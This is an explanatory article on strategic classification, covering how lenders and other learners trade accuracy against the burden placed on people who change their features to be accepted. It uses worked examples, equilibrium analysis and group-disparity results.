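# Welfare trade-offs between a learner and the agents it classifies

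## What do the learner and the agents each want, and how is their welfare measured?

A lender that uses a statistical rule to decide on loan applications wants to approve people who will repay and reject those who will not. The applicants want the loan. Once they know what the rule rewards, some change what the lender sees. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019) note in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* that even creditworthy Americans routinely open a certain number of credit lines within a certain period just to raise their scores. The lender can respond with a stricter rule, but then applicants who would have repaid anyway must do more to get a loan.

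Machine learning researchers use the term *strategic classification* for learning a classifier when the people it classifies change their features to get a favourable prediction. The *learner* is the party that trains and deploys the classifier, such as a bank, a school or an employer. The *agents* are the people being classified, who can change their features by spending effort or money. The two sides' interests conflict because a more accurate classifier may require more effort from the agents or refuse more of them.

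### The game between a lender and its applicants

Most later work builds on the model in *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), which opens with an example about school admission. The number of books in the parents' home predicts how well a child does at school, so an admissions office might want to use it. But books are cheap, and parents who hear about the rule can buy books nobody reads, which raises the count without changing the child's prospects. A change of this kind, which alters the prediction but not the true outcome, is *gaming*. If the parents' effort had made the child a better student, it would have been *improvement*, which the standard model leaves out. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) puts this distinction in causal terms.

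In the notation of Milli and colleagues the game runs as follows.

1. Each agent has features x (income, debts, number of accounts) and a label y, which is 1 if she would repay and 0 if she would default.
2. The learner publishes a rule f, which assigns 1 (accept) or 0 (reject) to every possible set of features.
3. The agent may change her features from x to x′ at a cost c(x, x′). Her utility is f(x′) − c(x, x′), so acceptance is worth 1 and the cost is a fraction or multiple of that.
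4. She chooses the x′ with the highest utility. This is her *best response*, Δ(x). If the rule already accepts her, or if getting accepted would cost more than it is worth, she stays where she is.
5. The learner's utility is its accuracy after the agents have responded, P(f(Δ(x)) = y).

Hardt and colleagues use the labels −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1. Acceptance is then worth 2 more than rejection, so an agent moves whenever moving costs her less than 2, and cost figures from the two papers must be rescaled before they can be compared. The game also depends on the learner seeing only x′. Levanon and Rosenfeld (2022) remark in *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives* that every modification would be futile if the learner could see the original x.

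The order of moves also matters. The learner publishes f first and can't change it when the agents respond, so it does best to choose f with their responses in mind. Economists call this a Stackelberg game. The *Stackelberg equilibrium* is the outcome when the learner picks the rule that serves it best, given that the agents will best-respond to whatever it picks. Lenders keep their rules secret instead, but Hardt and colleagues consider secrecy fragile, since information leaks and outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions.

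For example, an invented lender has applicants whose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Those who start at 50 or above will repay, and the rest will default. A loan is worth 1 to an applicant and faking one point of score costs 0.05, so nobody will fake more than 20 points. If the lender ignores faking and accepts scores of 50 or above, everyone who starts above 30 gets in and a fifth of its decisions are wrong. If it anticipates faking and requires 70, only applicants who start at 50 or above get in, and it makes no mistakes. The Stackelberg equilibrium is therefore a threshold of 70. Applicants who start between 50 and 70 would repay, but at this threshold they have to fake points to get a loan.

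Hardt and colleagues studied how the learner can maximize accuracy. They found an efficient algorithm that gets arbitrarily close to the best achievable accuracy when costs are *separable*, meaning roughly that the cost of a move is a number assigned to the agent's new position minus the number assigned to her old one. For general costs, they proved that even approximating the best accuracy is NP-hard. Their definition of the game includes the agents' average payoff, but only to predict what the agents will do. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, complain that the field still largely treats accuracy as the goal and users' behaviour as an obstacle to it.

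### When predictions move a whole population

Strategic classification models how individual agents respond to a classifier. *Performative prediction*, introduced by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) in *Performative Prediction*, models the population as a whole, in which deploying a model changes the data distribution on which it will be judged. This can happen without anyone gaming the model. When a bank predicts that a customer is likely to default and charges her a high interest rate, the high rate makes default more likely. Similarly, when drivers all follow a navigation system onto the road it predicts to be fastest, they jam that road, which is one of the guiding examples in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026).

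Write θ for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of features and outcomes that appears once the model is in use. If ℓ(Z; θ) is the model's loss on a data point Z, its *performative risk* is

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

The parameters enter twice, once through the loss and once through the distribution. A *performatively optimal* model θ_PO is one that minimises PR(θ). A *performatively stable* model θ_PS is one that satisfies

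θ_PS = arg min over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ_PS).

A stable model does at least as well as any other model when the distribution is held fixed at the one the stable model produced. A learner that retrains on data from that distribution gets the same model back.

Perdomo and colleagues show that the stable and optimal models can differ, using a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. A feature X is either +1 or −1. The model forecasts that the probability of heads is ½ + θX, and the true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, where ε is the strength of the forecast's influence. Under squared loss, the stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). Suppose μ and ε are both 0.2. When X is +1, the stable model forecasts 0.75, which is correct. The optimal model forecasts 0.83, which is too high because the true probability is then 0.77. But the higher forecast makes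 the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict, and the expected loss is slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188). The loss doesn't measure whether a more lopsided coin is good or bad for anyone.

Strategic classification is the special case in which D(θ) comes from best responses. Each agent (x, y) drawn from the original population replaces x with her best response to the model, and y stays the same. The Stackelberg equilibrium is then the performative optimum. For the invented lender the optimum is 70, but a cut-off of 65 is stable. Under that rule, everyone who starts between 45 and 65 ends up with a score of exactly 65. Three quarters of them will repay, so no other cut-off does better on this data. A lender that retrained every year would stay at 65 and keep lending to the defaulters who start between 45 and 50. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that checking whether a model is stable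 requires only the data it produces, but to check whether it is optimal, one must compare it with every other model, each evaluated on the data it would produce.

Both definitions concern the learner's loss. To say anything about the agents' welfare one has to go back to individuals and what they pay.

### Measuring what happens to the agents

Milli and colleagues proposed *social burden*. For each agent they take the least she would have to spend for the rule to accept her, and they average this over the agents who truly qualify:

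B(f) = E[min c(x, x′) over all x′ with f(x′) = 1, given y = 1].

Social burden counts the effort or money an agent would need to be accepted, whether or not the agent spends it. The *social gap* is the difference in social burden between two groups.

The natural alternative is to measure agents' welfare by their utility. The *utility of qualified agents* is the average of f(Δ(x)) − c(x, Δ(x)) over agents with y = 1, so it adds the benefit of the loan and subtracts the effort. *Aggregate agent utility* is the same average over all agents, including those who will default. It is the agents' payoff in the original game of Hardt and colleagues. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) instead uses a "cost of strategy", the effort that qualified agents actually put in.

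For the invented lender the numbers come out like this:

| Cut-off | Accuracy | Social burden | Effort qualified agents spend | Utility of qualified agents | Aggregate agent utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 65 | 95% | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 70 | 100% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 80 | 90% | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

As the lender's threshold rises from 50 to 70, the lender gains and the applicants lose in every column. This is an instance of a theorem that Milli and colleagues proved for a broad class of cost functions. From 70 to 80, social burden more than doubles, but the effort that qualified applicants spend does not change, because those who start between 50 and 60 have given up.

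Dana, one of the applicants, starts at 60 and would repay. At a cut-off of 70 she spends 0.5, gets a loan worth 1 and comes out 0.5 ahead. If the lender raises the cut-off to 85, reaching it would cost her 1.25, so she does nothing and goes without the loan. Dana is then better off measured by the effort she spends, which falls from 0.5 to 0, but worse off measured by her burden, which rises from 0.5 to 1.25, or by her utility, which falls from 0.5 to 0. Effort alone is therefore a poor guide to her welfare. Burden is odd too, because it keeps growing if the cut-off rises to 95, although Dana has already lost the loan and has nothing more to lose.

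Milli and colleagues preferred burden to the alternatives because it assumes less. They doubt that people respond optimally, and utility is meaningful only if people do. Burden measures what acceptance requires of a person, which is the same however people behave. They left out unqualified agents because a loan to someone who will default can do her lasting harm. That seems a fair worry about aggregate agent utility, since at a cut-off of 50, a sixth of the 0.60 in the table is the net gain of people who will default. Their trade-off between accuracy and burden, the central question here, also holds when utility replaces burden. Their results on the social gap depend more on the choice of measure. The gap between groups remains when measured in utility, but it need not widen as the learner raises its threshold.

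All of these measures treat effort only as a burden. That is right for unread books but wrong for an applicant who pays down her debts and becomes a safer borrower. Xie and Zhang (2024), in *Non-linear Welfare-Aware Strategic Learning*, study agents who can truly change, and argue that such effort is not necessarily a burden. Let h(x) be the probability that an agent with features x qualifies, and x* her features after she has responded. They measure improvement as the average of h(x*) − h(x). This can disagree with a simpler measure, the share of agents who improve, because one agent's steep decline may outweigh small gains by nine others. Xie and Zhang therefore also track "safety", the average of min{h(x*) − h(x), 0}, which counts only the declines.

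Their third measure carries the name *agent welfare*, though it is a good deal narrower than the name suggests. It is the extent to which the rule underestimates people:

AW(f) = E[min{f(x) − h(x), 0}],

where f(x) is now the probability that the rule accepts an agent with features x. The best possible value is zero. Dana scores −1 at a cut-off of 70 and −1 again at 85, because the formula looks at her original features, on which the lender would reject her in both cases. That she gets the loan in one case and not in the other makes no difference. A rule that accepts everyone gets a perfect zero, and it has no social burden either, so neither measure can guide a lender unless it sits next to some measure of accuracy.

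Xie and Zhang give an example in which a perfectly accurate rule leads applicants to become less fit for the job. A company is hiring for a junior post, and fitness for it is h(x) = 4x(1 − x), where x is ability on a scale from 0 to 1, so fitness peaks at a middling level. The company uses h itself as its rule, so accuracy and agent welfare are both as high as they can be. The applicants all start at x = 0.4, where their fitness is 0.96. They can see only the slope of the rule at their own position, and they infer from it that more ability is better. If moving from x to x′ has a cost of (x′ − x)², they move to 0.8, which is past the peak, and their fitness drops to 0.64.

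*Partial Fairness Awareness* (2026) uses another definition, which counts an agent towards social welfare only if she is truly qualified and the classifier accepts her. This leaves out what she spent, so Dana at a cut-off of 70 would count as much as an applicant who started at 90 and did nothing.

The learner's accuracy is not a substitute for these measures either. In experiments on real data, *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) plots the accuracy of many trained models against their social burden, and models with similar accuracy impose very different burdens. The trend is noisy, but the heaviest burdens occur at middling accuracy, and the most accurate models impose lighter, less scattered ones. These results do not refute the trade-off in the table, which comes from moving one cut-off along one scale. They suggest, however, that a learner choosing among quite different models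 may be able to reduce the burden on its agents somewhat without losing accuracy.

### Agents who want a correct prediction

The agents discussed so far have all wanted a positive prediction. Levanon and Rosenfeld separate predictions *about* people, as in lending and hiring, from predictions *for* people, as in search engines and recommendation systems. Someone using a film recommender wants it to predict correctly which films she will like, not to predict that she will like everything.

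An agent who wants acceptance maximises 1{f(x′) = 1} − ½c(x, x′), where 1{·} equals 1 if the statement in the braces is true and 0 otherwise. (The ½ is there because Levanon and Rosenfeld use the labels −1 and 1, under which acceptance is worth 2.) An agent who wants a correct prediction instead maximises 1{f(x′) = ỹ} − ½c(x, x′), where ỹ is her own, possibly mistaken, idea of her true label. In this second case, her private knowledge helps the learner. Levanon and Rosenfeld call a task *incentive-aligned* if some classifier makes no more errors on the features that agents have modified than the best classifier makes on unmodified ones. This definition counts only errors, so the learner's accuracy could still depend on agents incurring high modification costs.

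Accuracy and welfare are different quantities, even when everyone wants accurate predictions. Sadi, Saig and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Welfare-Optimal Classification with Accuracy Auctions*, give each user a private value v for a correct prediction and define welfare as the average of v · 1{y = ŷ}, where ŷ is the prediction. This equals accuracy if every v is 1. Otherwise the gap between them can be arbitrarily large. Suppose nine users value a correct diagnosis at 1 and a tenth, who is seriously ill, values it at 100. A classifier that is right only about the nine has 90% accuracy and a total welfare of 9, while one that is right only about the tenth has 10% accuracy and a total welfare of 100. Rosenfeld and Xu make the same point more generally by writing welfare as a weighted average of users' utilities, with weights that a planner chooses. Maximising accuracy is then the special case in which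 people care only about correctness, all care equally, and all have equal weight. A learner that trains for accuracy makes these choices, even if unintentionally, although training for welfare directly has its own drawbacks.

### Signalling, the economic ancestor

Economists had described this conflict decades earlier for the case where agents want acceptance. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, imagines an employer who cannot tell workers with a productivity of 1 from workers with a productivity of 2, and so pays a wage of 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive ones ½, and it teaches them nothing useful. For any y* between 1 and 2, only the productive workers find it worth studying. This confirms the employer's belief that education marks out productive people, much as a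 performatively stable model remains the best fit to the data it has produced. Raising y* from 1.1 to 1.9 costs each productive worker another 0.4 and, in Spence's words, improves the sorting "not one bit". If half the workers are of each type, everyone would be better off with no signalling and a flat wage of 1.5. Spence grants that putting the right people in the right jobs has a value to society which the example leaves out, and that productive workers can gain from signalling when they are a minority. He also names loans and consumer credit among the markets to which the analysis applies. The lender differs from the employer in that moving its cut-off from 50 to 70 does improve the sorting, which is a gain to weigh against what its applicants spend.

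## Why does guarding against gaming cost the people who are classified?

The hypothetical lender could keep out defaulters only by raising its cut-off from 50 to 70, because it couldn't tell an inflated score from an honest one and had to discount them all. The higher cut-off forced some reliable applicants to fake points too. Milli and colleagues proved in 2019 that the same conflict arises in any population and with any rule, provided that agents respond perfectly, their true labels stay fixed, and the cost of changing features follows a certain pattern.

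### Reducing any rule to a threshold

For the invented lender, a score of 50 separated the people who would repay from those who would default. With real features, a lender can only estimate how likely someone is to repay. Milli and colleagues therefore use the *outcome likelihood* ℓ(x), the probability that an agent with true features x qualifies. If nobody gamed, the most accurate rule would accept everyone with a likelihood of at least 0.5, because each of them is at least as likely to qualify as not.

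Their condition on costs is that they are *outcome monotonic*, which has three parts:

- Moving to features with a higher likelihood costs something, while moving to features with the same or a lower likelihood is free.
- The lower an agent starts, the more she pays to reach a given likelihood.
- The higher an agent aims, the more she pays.

The idea is that people have to work to look like a better prospect but not to look like a worse one. For example, paying back loans is harder than going bankrupt. Together, the three parts imply that the cost of a move depends only on the likelihoods at its start and end.

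This assumes that any two profiles with the same likelihood are equally hard to reach. If earning more and opening two extra accounts would each raise an applicant's likelihood from 0.5 to 0.6, both must be equally hard for her. That rules out any easy imitation of a hard achievement, such as the unread books in the example Hardt and colleagues used to introduce the problem.

Under this condition, every rule has the same effect as a simple threshold. For any rule, let τ be the lowest likelihood among the profiles it accepts. An agent who starts below τ has no reason to aim higher than τ, so she moves to an accepted profile at τ if acceptance is worth the effort and otherwise stays put. An agent who starts above τ but is rejected can move down to that same profile without effort. For example, a rule that accepted only likelihoods between 0.6 and 0.7 would also let in all the stronger applicants,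 because they could effortlessly make themselves look worse. The rule therefore accepts the same people, and requires the same effort from them, as the rule "accept if the likelihood is at least τ". This holds even if the learner doesn't know the likelihoods.

### Why accuracy and burden rise together

Only τ can still vary, so we look at what happens as it rises. Accepting an agent with likelihood l is right with probability l, and rejecting her is right with probability 1 − l, so accepting her instead of rejecting her changes expected accuracy by 2l − 1. Expected accuracy therefore rises if l is above 0.5 and falls if l is below 0.5.

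As the threshold τ rises, fewer agents find it worth reaching, and those with the lowest likelihoods drop out first. Accuracy rises while the dropouts have likelihoods below 0.5 and falls once the threshold starts to exclude people above 0.5. Accuracy therefore has a single peak, at a threshold τ*, which is the Stackelberg equilibrium. When costs are continuous, τ* is the highest threshold that someone with a likelihood of exactly 0.5 would still find worth reaching. It can't lie below τ₀ = 0.5, the best threshold without gaming. Any lower threshold already admits everyone above 0.5 along with some people below it, so raising it toward 0.5 would exclude only people below 0.5.

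Burden is simpler. Each agent's cheapest route to acceptance can only get longer as τ rises, so the average over qualified agents never falls.

A burden that never falls could still stay flat while accuracy improves, and then the learner would gain without harming anyone. Milli and colleagues rule this out. If two thresholds differ in accuracy, some agents must get in under the lower one but not the higher one. Their cost of acceptance rises from at most 1, the value of acceptance, to more than 1. Milli and colleagues assume that everyone has at least some chance of being qualified, so these agents count in the average and the burden is strictly higher. Any threshold more accurate than τ₀ therefore also imposes a higher burden than τ₀.

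The learner thus faces a trade-off only between τ₀, which ignores gaming, and τ*, which maximises accuracy but imposes the highest burden in that interval. The paper's abstract puts the result more broadly, as if every gain for the learner raised the burden, but the theorem does not quite imply this. A lender whose threshold is above τ* can lower it to τ* and gain accuracy while reducing its applicants' burden.

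### A worked example

Suppose a second lender has applicants whose likelihoods are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A loan is worth 1 to each of them, and raising one's apparent likelihood costs 4 per unit, so nobody will move up by more than 0.25. At a threshold τ, everyone who starts at a = τ − 0.25 or higher gets in. The lender is right about the people below a who would default and the people above a who would repay, which gives

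accuracy = ∫₀ᵃ (1 − l) dl + ∫ₐ¹ l dl = 0.5 + a − a².

This peaks at a = 0.5, so τ* is 0.75. For the burden, the average runs over qualified applicants only, and these are more common at high likelihoods (their density at l is 2l):

burden = ∫₀^τ 4(τ − l) · 2l dl = (4/3)τ³.

| Threshold | Share who get in | Accuracy | Social burden | Effort spent, averaged over all agents | Aggregate agent utility |
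|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 68.8% | 0.167 | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| 0.625 | 62.5% | 73.4% | 0.326 | 0.125 | 0.500 |
| 0.75 | 50% | 75.0% | 0.563 | 0.125 | 0.375 |

The middle threshold achieves three quarters of the possible gain in accuracy with about 40% of the extra burden. Raising it the rest of the way to τ* adds less accuracy and more burden than the first part did. The people this excludes have nearly even odds of repaying, so the lender gains little by rejecting them, while the burden grows faster as the threshold rises.

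Out of every 1,000 applicants, the lender rejects 250 at a threshold of 0.75 whom it would have accepted at 0.5. About 156 of them would have defaulted and 94 would have repaid. Total effort is the same at both thresholds, because the quarter of applicants just below each one exert an average effort of 0.5. The loss in aggregate agent utility from raising the threshold therefore comes entirely from the additional rejections.

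Raising the threshold changes who makes the effort. At a threshold of 0.5, these applicants have likelihoods of repaying between 0.25 and 0.5, and most would default. At 0.75, their likelihoods are between 0.5 and 0.75, and most would repay. The average qualified applicant's cost rises from 0.083 to 0.146. The lender has therefore moved much of the cost of gaming from the applicants it wanted to stop to those it wanted to accept.

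If nobody could fake anything, the lender would set its threshold at 0.5, accept the top half of applicants and be right 75% of the time. With gaming, the Stackelberg threshold accepts the same people, so the lender is right just as often. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* gives it as a known result that, in the field's standard model, the best accuracy a learner can reach is the same with gaming as without it. In this example, the result requires faking to be hard enough that applicants can't move up by more than 0.5. Otherwise even a threshold of 1 would let in some who start below 0.5. A learner that defends itself optimally therefore loses no accuracy to gaming, but applicants between 0.5 and 0.75 bear the burden of raising their scores to get the same result that honest scores would have produced.

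Milli and colleagues say that the best choice within the interval depends on the circumstances. In one of their examples, an aid organisation uses a model to decide where help should go after a disaster. The people who truly need help may find it very hard to change their features, which is a reason to avoid a strict threshold. But the organisation has limited supplies, and each false claim uses up some of them, so it also has a reason not to ignore gaming. They conclude that it should choose a threshold in between.

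### Why a learner that doesn't commit is more lenient

In a *Nash equilibrium*, unlike a Stackelberg equilibrium, neither side commits in advance. The learner's threshold is its best reply to the features it currently sees, and those features are the agents' best reply to the threshold. This is close to performative stability. Milli and colleagues proved that, if costs are continuous and every likelihood occurs in the population, the Nash thresholds form an interval, and the strictest of them is the Stackelberg threshold τ*. All the others impose a lower burden.

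In the worked example, the Nash thresholds run from 0.625 to 0.75. Applicants who have gamed all end up at the threshold τ, where the lender can't tell them apart, so it must accept or reject them all. It is willing to accept them if at least half qualify. They started between τ − 0.25 and τ, so their average likelihood of qualifying is τ − 0.125, which reaches one half when τ is 0.625. If the threshold were above 0.75, the lender would see people with better than even odds who had given up on reaching it, and would want to lower it to accept them.

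A lender with a threshold of 0.625 would be more accurate at 0.75, but it has no reason to move if it takes applicants' current features as given. On that assumption, a slightly higher threshold would reject the entire crowd at 0.625, in which good and bad risks are equally common, so accuracy would stay the same. A lender that can commit to a threshold knows that most of the crowd will raise their features to meet a higher one and only the weakest will drop out. Commitment therefore lets the lender use applicants' own effort to sort them, much as Spence's employer used education, and this sorting creates the additional burden.

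Milli and colleagues offer this as a second argument for Nash equilibria. The first, which Brückner and colleagues made in 2012, is that the Stackelberg solution is too conservative because people don't respond optimally. Under Nash play, the learner no longer moves first, and neither do the agents.

The lenient equilibria are fragile. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, proved that if any fraction of agents, however small, never change their features while the rest respond perfectly, no stable threshold exists. In the worked example, when the threshold is 0.625, only applicants who never respond remain between 0.375 and 0.625. Those above 0.5 are good risks, so the lender drops its threshold to 0.5. It loses nothing at first, because everyone who gamed is at 0.625 and gets in either way. But next time the gamers go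 only as far as 0.5, where most of the crowd are bad risks. The lender raises its threshold slightly to exclude them, they follow, and the climb starts again. If a tenth of applicants never respond, a lender that keeps retraining will climb to about 0.62, fall back to 0.5, and repeat this indefinitely. The lender can still choose to be lenient by fixing its threshold at 0.625, but retraining alone won't keep it there.

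### Costs that nobody would pay

One objection to the theorem is that burden, its measure of harm, keeps growing after an agent has given up, as in Dana's case. At the threshold of 0.75, the burden is 0.563, but qualified applicants spend only 0.146 on average. An applicant who starts at 0.1 and would repay the loan adds 2.6 to the sum, although the loan is worth only 1 to her.

Social burden can rise even when qualified applicants become better off on average. Suppose the cost of faking rises from 4 to 10 per unit. Applicants can now move up by only 0.1, and the Stackelberg threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.6. The lender accepts the same half of applicants as before, their total spending drops from 0.125 to 0.05, and the average utility of qualified applicants rises from 0.604 to 0.697. But social burden rises from 0.563 to 0.72, because the applicants who are rejected in both cases would now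 have to spend more to be accepted.

One way to fix this is to cap each agent's burden at 1, since that is the most she can lose. The capped burden is 1 minus the utility of qualified agents, because an agent who gets in has a utility of 1 minus her cost and an agent who gives up has a utility of 0. The theorem also holds for utility, so the trade-off remains. In the worked example, the utility of qualified applicants is 0.854, 0.745 and 0.604 at the three thresholds, so the middle one still gives three quarters of the accuracy gain for 44% of the loss in utility. The objection therefore seems to matter little when a learner is choosing between thresholds for the same agents. It matters a good deal when comparing situations with different costs, where utility is the better measure.

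### Rules with many features, and labels that change

The assumption about costs is harder to defend because it reduces everything about a person to one scale. Evidence from cases where these conditions don't hold suggests that the conflict remains but is less rigid.

*Ambiguous Strategic Classification* includes an artificial test with two features, in which the cost of a move is the distance travelled and no straight line separates the two classes. A linear rule trained as if nobody would game reached 62.9% accuracy once agents responded, with a very low burden. One trained to anticipate gaming reached 88.4%, with a very high burden. The first rule's only mistakes were accepting unqualified agents, while the second's were rejecting qualified ones. This is the same trade-off as in the theorem. The theorem fits the paper's models of real data less well. Their burdens differed widely at similar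 accuracy, which on a single scale can happen only if one of the models is stricter than τ*. With many features, a learner also chooses *which* features to reward, and some burden honest people more than others do. Milli and colleagues give the example of standardised tests, which can cost applicants hundreds of dollars and which a university drops because they add little to the quality of its admissions.

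The conflict also arises with neural networks. In *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical*, Geary, Gao and Gouk (2026) developed a training method that accounts for how each adjustment to the network will change the agents' responses. In tests on nine datasets with simulated gaming, accuracy was higher than with ordinary training on seven, though some of the differences were within the margin of error. On a loan-default dataset, accuracy rose from 61.2% to 64.2%.

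Geary and colleagues illustrate this cost with a network trained to resist gaming on two interlocking crescents of points, one representing qualified agents and the other unqualified agents. The network did poorly on the points in their original positions. Once the agents had moved in response, it classified all the qualified ones correctly and kept out some of the unqualified ones. The defence therefore worked only because the qualified agents gamed too. The researchers acknowledge that under such a model, people who would never have gamed must choose between gaming and risking rejection, and they say nobody has yet found an adequate solution.

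The theorem also assumes that effort can't change the labels. If effort makes applicants better borrowers, a higher threshold may be worth its burden. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) identifies conditions under which the learner and the agents both gain. Some groups may also carry much more of the burden than others, which an average over all qualified agents doesn't show.

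### Agents who don't respond perfectly

The assumption that agents know the rule exactly and respond to it perfectly is the one most clearly at odds with the facts. If they did, there would be a spike of people exactly at a threshold and nobody just below it. Jagadeesan and colleagues looked for this pattern in earlier data and mostly didn't find it. American lenders commonly required a credit score of 620 for their best rates, but a dataset of scores from 2003 shows neither a spike nor a gap there. Restaurant ratings on Yelp show no jump at the points where the site rounds up to the next half star, even though an extra half star brings in customers and restaurants can post fake reviews.

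New York's high school exit exams are an exception. Scores bunched just above the pass marks because the teachers who graded the exams raised scores that fell just short. The bunching disappeared after a 2012 grading reform. The teachers knew the rule and had full control over the score. Students also know the pass mark, but they can't aim for it as precisely.

The usual refinements of the model don't solve the problem. Letting costs differ between agents changes who moves, but everyone who moves still stops exactly at the threshold. If agents respond only approximately optimally, some will move past the threshold, but none will stop before it.

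This matters for welfare because of what a learner does when it assumes perfect response. Jagadeesan and colleagues consider a single score, where a higher score means a higher chance of being qualified, and allow agents to behave in any way that meets a few mild conditions:

- Agents never spend more than acceptance is worth to them.
- An agent who gets in at one threshold would also get in at any lower one.
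- Agents with the same features respond in the same way on average, whether or not they are truly qualified.

This class includes perfect responders, people who never respond, and many cases in between. The proof shows that the most accurate threshold for any population in the class is no stricter than the one for perfect responders. (If several thresholds tie for most accurate, the result applies to the lowest.) Burden depends only on the threshold, so assuming perfect response also leads to the highest burden in the class.

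In the worked example, however applicants behave, nobody who starts below 0.5 can qualify at a threshold of 0.75, because reaching it would cost more than the loan is worth. A higher threshold therefore can't exclude any more bad risks and can only exclude good ones. So a lender never needs a threshold above 0.75, and needs one that high only if everyone who could profit from gaming does so without error.

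As an alternative, Jagadeesan and colleagues propose the *noisy response* model. Each agent perceives the threshold with a random error, normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and responds perfectly to what she perceives. Some agents then do more than they need to, some fall just short and gain nothing from their effort, and some give up although they could have reached the threshold. The spike and the gap disappear. Stable thresholds exist again, at least in the local sense that the learner gains nothing from small adjustments, and they still exist when the population includes people who never respond. When cost is the distance moved, the burden at the learner's optimum is strictly lower than under perfect response. In simulations with 100,000 agents, the burden kept falling as the noise grew.

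The table below shows the results of the different assumptions in the worked example. The last two columns show what happens if the lender wrongly assumes perfect response and sets its threshold at 0.75.

| How applicants respond | Best threshold | Accuracy | Social burden | Aggregate agent utility | Accuracy at 0.75 | Aggregate agent utility at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All perfectly | 0.75 | 75.0% | 0.563 | 0.375 | 75.0% | 0.375 |
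| Half perfectly, half never | 0.625 | 73.4% | 0.326 | 0.438 | 71.9% | 0.313 |
| All with noise (σ = 0.1) | 0.585 | 74.1% | 0.267 | 0.375 | 71.4% | 0.210 |
| None at all | 0.5 | 75.0% | 0.167 | 0.500 | 68.8% | 0.250 |

In every row but the first, a lender at 0.75 is stricter than its own interests require. Its threshold is beyond the peak, where the trade-off doesn't apply, so lowering it would improve the lender's decisions and leave applicants better off. If half of applicants never respond, lowering the threshold to 0.625 raises accuracy by 1.5 percentage points and cuts the burden by more than 40%. Jagadeesan and colleagues conclude from their theorem that, morally, a learner shouldn't adopt the most harmful of several plausible models of behaviour. Judging by the accuracy figures, it often has a selfish reason not to as well. To find out how noisy responses are without trying out harmful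 rules on anyone, Jagadeesan and colleagues suggest asking a random sample of people what they think the rule is.

Aggregate agent utility is 0.375 in both the first and third rows, so noise doesn't benefit agents overall, even though the burden in the third row is less than half as high. The threshold is lower there, but many applicants spend effort and still miss it, and burden doesn't count wasted effort. Noisy applicants are better off when the lender knows they are noisy, which raises their utility from 0.210 to 0.375.

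Agents' mistakes don't reliably help the learner either. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) models agents who know that several features count but misjudge how much each one weighs. Some put effort into the wrong features and fall short, while others work to reach a threshold they had already passed. Although these agents are worse at gaming, the learner does worse with them than with perfect responders if mainly qualified agents fall short and unqualified ones overshoot. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), a survey of the field, covers other departures from the standard model, including agents who settle for any change that fools the classifier and is worth making, instead of looking for the one that takes the least effort.

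People also get better at gaming with practice. Milli and colleagues mention self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to trade tips on gaming Amazon's book recommendations. A learner can rarely predict how fast such knowledge will spread. Milli and colleagues suggest that the learner start at the threshold it would use if nobody gamed and raise it gradually towards τ*, so that honest applicants don't face a higher threshold before gaming has begun.

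## Who bears the cost, and do subsidies help?

Of two applicants who would both repay a loan, one may need far more effort to get it, either because she starts with a lower score or because each extra point takes her more effort. Milli and colleagues study these two disadvantages separately and prove that, under either one, a stricter threshold widens the social gap, the difference between two groups' burdens. They warn that a large gap may deter qualified people in the worse-placed group from applying, and that those who apply and are accepted may still carry the burden afterwards, for example as student loans.

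### Lower scores or higher costs

Call the better-placed group A and the other group B. Group B is *disadvantaged in features* if its qualified members tend to look less promising than group A's. Formally, this means that F_B(l) > F_A(l) for every l between 0 and 1, where F_A(l) and F_B(l) are the shares of each group's qualified members whose outcome likelihood is l or lower.

This can happen even when the two groups are equally qualified. Milli and colleagues give the example of grammatical errors in job applications. Careless applicants make more of them, so errors predict a worse employee. But non-native speakers also make them even when they are careful, so a careful non-native speaker looks less promising than an equally careful native speaker.

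The first theorem is that if group B is disadvantaged in features, the social gap is positive at every threshold and grows as the threshold rises. It relies on the same cost assumptions as the general trade-off between accuracy and burden, and also assumes that the saving an agent gets from starting slightly higher does not shrink as the threshold rises. This extra assumption holds for costs that are proportional to the distance moved or grow faster than the distance.

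With proportional costs the result is easy to see. If raising one's likelihood costs α per unit, the gap at a threshold τ is

gap(τ) = α ∫₀^τ [F_B(l) − F_A(l)] dl.

Each small rise in the threshold adds the same cost for every qualified person below it, and a larger share of group B is below it.

Group B is *disadvantaged in cost* if every change of features costs its members k times what it costs members of group A, where k > 1. The cost need not be money. When universities let new parents stop the tenure clock for a year, the gap between men's and women's tenure rates grew. The suggested reason is that women did more of the childcare, so research during that year cost them more.

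The second theorem assumes that the qualified members of both groups have the same distribution of features. For any two qualified agents with the same features, the cheapest route to acceptance is then the same, but the one in group B pays k times as much for it. Averaging over each group gives

burden_B = k · burden_A, so gap = burden_B − burden_A = (k − 1) · burden_A.

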